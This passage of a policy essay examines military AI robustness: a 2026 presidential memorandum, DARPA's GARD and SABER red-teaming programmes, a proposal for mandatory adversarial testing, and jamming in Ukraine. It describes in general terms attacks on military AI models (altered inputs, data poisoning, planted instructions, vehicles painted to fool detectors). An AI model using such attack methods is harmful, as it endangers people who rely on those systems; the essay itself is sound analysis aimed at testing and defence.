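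### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security, is the best evidence that the US government still wants robustness. President Trump signed it on 5 June, after the opening months of the Iran campaign. It requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and directs them to prioritize research on these qualities.

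The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions". A detector that works in fog would satisfy much of this definition. The definition does not mention deliberate attacks, though they arguably count as unusual circumstances. The memorandum instead mentions them in its definition of incident response, which covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from failures. An agency could therefore claim to have met the robustness requirement without testing its models against such attacks.

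Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not say which office is responsible for assurance and provides no money for it. The first objection is only partly right, because the memorandum gives the defence secretary, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to write a joint assurance strategy and standard testing methods. But it does not put any one office in charge of testing each system before use. The research and a planned AI test range also depend on Congress for funding. Kane and Chaudhry also attribute the one-month deployment deadline to this memorandum, but that deadline comes from Hegseth's January strategy and does not appear in the memorandum's public text.

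Small Wars Journal (2026) points out that the memorandum drops its predecessor's requirement for several layers of review before deployment. Two former officials, writing separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, worry less about the text than about how agencies will apply it. Vinh Nguyen, who led responsible AI at the National Security Agency, thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards, but he warns that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it. Michael Horowitz, formerly of the Pentagon, sees more continuity than change in the policy and doubts that people will trust the administration to carry it out.

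Some officers want robustness for purely practical reasons. The US Army plans to use AI agents that respond automatically to attacks on its networks. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official asks for help securing the agents, because vulnerable ones would give an enemy more to attack. People who defend computer networks know the threat from experience, since they face attacks all the time, even in peacetime.

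### GARD and SABER

DARPA has spent years on the problem, first developing defences and now learning how to attack fielded systems. Its earlier programme was called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). DARPA's programme page, *GARD*, describes attacks that need less and less knowledge of the target while becoming stronger against defences.

GARD produced Armory, a testbed in which researchers can test their defences against known attacks in different scenarios. Armory uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme and that GARD helped to develop (DARPA, 2021). DARPA planned to wind GARD down in fiscal 2024, according to DefenseScoop (2024). Turek, a DARPA official, said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and added noise, and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital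 and AI Office.

Hegseth's strategy has changed that office's priority by making it responsible for getting new models into use within 30 days and for tracking how quickly projects deploy them. Weapons programmes may not use GARD's tools even though the office has them, because a programme manager still has to find time for the tests and accept any loss of clean accuracy.

SABER, the newer programme, aims to find out how well attacks work against real military vehicles and drones. When it began in March 2025, its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, said that the military had no well-developed way to check fielded battlefield AI for such weaknesses, as DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) reports. The plan, described in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, has four stages:

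1. Spend four months planning the experiments.
2. Spend nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles in four exercises, measuring how well both attackers and defenders do.
3. Repeat the exercises with drones.
4. Review the results and write down the tactics and procedures that worked.

Bastian wants the attackers to target sensors, data links and the surroundings as well as the model. Military Aerospace's *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reports that BAE Systems has a $3.9 million SABER contract, under which it will combine physical attacks on AI with cyber attacks and electronic warfare.

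No results from the exercises appear to be public yet. DARPA asked for proposals by May 2025 and planned 24 months of work, so the programme is unlikely to finish before the middle of 2027. It tests vehicles and drones that DARPA thought the military could deploy within one to three years, so some may enter service before anyone knows how easy they are to fool.

SABER shows that the Pentagon takes the threat seriously enough to pay for research. But the programme tests systems instead of hardening them, so someone else has to act on its findings. Hegseth cut one of its partners, the operational test office, about two months after the programme began.

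### A proposal for mandatory attacks during testing

Courtney proposes requiring every US military AI programme to test its model against deliberate attacks, including altered inputs, poisoned training data and planted instructions, before moving on to later tests. The results would go into the model's standard documentation, so that another service considering the model could see how it performs under attack as well as in ordinary use. This would give buyers a reason not to choose on clean accuracy alone.

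To make this compatible with fast deployment, Courtney would vary the time allowed for certification according to the risk:

| Use of the model | Certification |
|---|---|
| Office work, such as summarising documents | Automated checks within 72 hours |
| Support for missions, such as intelligence analysis | 15-day review of another service's certification |
| Targeting, autonomous weapons and combat systems | Full review, with no fixed deadline |

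The scheme would protect the most dangerous systems from the 30-day target, but its automated checks resemble the fixed tests that image and language researchers found too easy. Office tools are also not always low-risk, because a model that summarises documents could mislead an analyst about an enemy unit. Courtney does not estimate what the scheme would cost and acknowledges this as a limitation.

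Congress has already required part of the work in the defence act for fiscal 2026, which gave the Pentagon 180 days to write a security policy for AI that covers threats such as planted instructions and tampering with models. A separate team has until June 2027 to produce a common framework for assessing models. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these requirements because they come from a law. Courtney complains that the security rules and the operational tests remain separate, so a programme can pass the tests without showing how its model responds to an attack.

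### Jamming in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine shows that armies will accept extra expense and reduced performance to resist attack when they need that resistance to keep fighting. Jamming can cut a drone off from its pilot or from satellite navigation. Kunertova describes engineers racing to build drones that can navigate without either, using limited onboard power. One method compares the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. Both sides also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands without radio. The fibre adds weight and expense, and its length limits the drone's range.

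A simple calculation shows why an army might accept a large increase in price. Suppose that jamming stops a share j of ordinary drones and none of the resistant ones, and that the two kinds are otherwise equally good. A resistant drone is better value if its price is less than

$$\frac{1}{1-j}$$

times the price of an ordinary one. If jamming stops 60% of ordinary drones, a resistant drone is worth up to 2.5 times as much. If disguises fool the vision models on 10% of drones, a drone with a perfectly hardened model is worth only about 1.1 times as much, even if hardening does not reduce its clean accuracy. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show that an army can sensibly spend heavily against jamming and very little against adversarial examples.

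Jamming resembles an attack on a model because the enemy interferes with what the drone receives, and each side adapts to the other's methods. But jamming is much easier to notice. A pilot sees the picture break up, and several crews may lose drones in the same area on the same day. When a detector misses a truck painted to fool it, the drone keeps flying and perhaps nobody learns that the truck was there.

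The remedies also differ. A fibre-optic cable protects a drone's control link from jamming but doesn't help a vision model recognise a disguised vehicle. Drones that avoid jamming by navigating or finding targets on their own rely more on vision models, so the enemy has more reason to attack those models instead of jamming the drones. Russia's painted trucks may be an early example of such an attack.

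Ukraine is therefore good evidence that armies will accept higher costs to resist frequent, obvious attacks, but much weaker evidence that they will do the same for attacks they cannot see.

### China and other states

There is little comparable evidence from other countries. The Gobi Desert exercise that Defense One described shows that Chinese units practise deceiving an enemy's AI. China's military therefore presumably knows that its own AI is vulnerable, but the exercise doesn't show whether the military hardens its models or tests them before use.

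American claims about rivals are weak evidence of whether those rivals cut robustness. In the June memorandum, the White House accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but gives no examples. The accusation concerns oversight, not resistance to attack, and a government that wants to move faster has a reason to believe that its rivals are careless.

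NATO is preparing for a war rather than fighting one, so its members face different pressures from Russia and Ukraine. Kunertova's interviews and a workshop with experts suggest more concern about other threats than about altered images. The experts thought an enemy would most likely blind sensors, spread misinformation, damage undersea cables or spy on suppliers. They also considered people the most vulnerable part of a military AI system, ahead of data and algorithms. If NATO planners share this view, they may spend little on adversarial training even without time pressure.

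### Which costs armed forces cut first

The United States has cut independent testing first, as shown by the test office's lost positions and the 30-day target. Testing delays every system, even sound ones, and its main benefit is preventing failures, which is hard to see. Adversarial training is a less obvious thing to cut because it adds only hours or days of computing to many projects. Armies may also have little of it to cut, since neither the US strategy nor the Pentagon's test manual seems to require it.

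Enemy attacks can lead armed forces to reverse such cuts if commanders notice the effects and recognise the cause. Commanders can do both with jamming, but often not with attacks on models. Kunertova warns that foreign interference becomes harder to tell from an ordinary malfunction as AI systems grow more complex. A commander who blames the failures on a bad model may ask for a newer one instead of a hardened one.

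Weak testing makes this mistake more likely, because an army that doesn't look for attacks will underestimate how often they happen. In the earlier illustration of an arms race, a state that faced attacks on 30% of inputs but believed the rate was 20% would choose a robustness of 0.22 instead of 0.5. Its detector would then classify 15% of attacked inputs correctly instead of 35%, making the weapon worse even for a state that considered only its own interests.

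When an army does identify an attack, it will probably retrain its models against that attack before it restores the testing that might reveal the enemy's next one.
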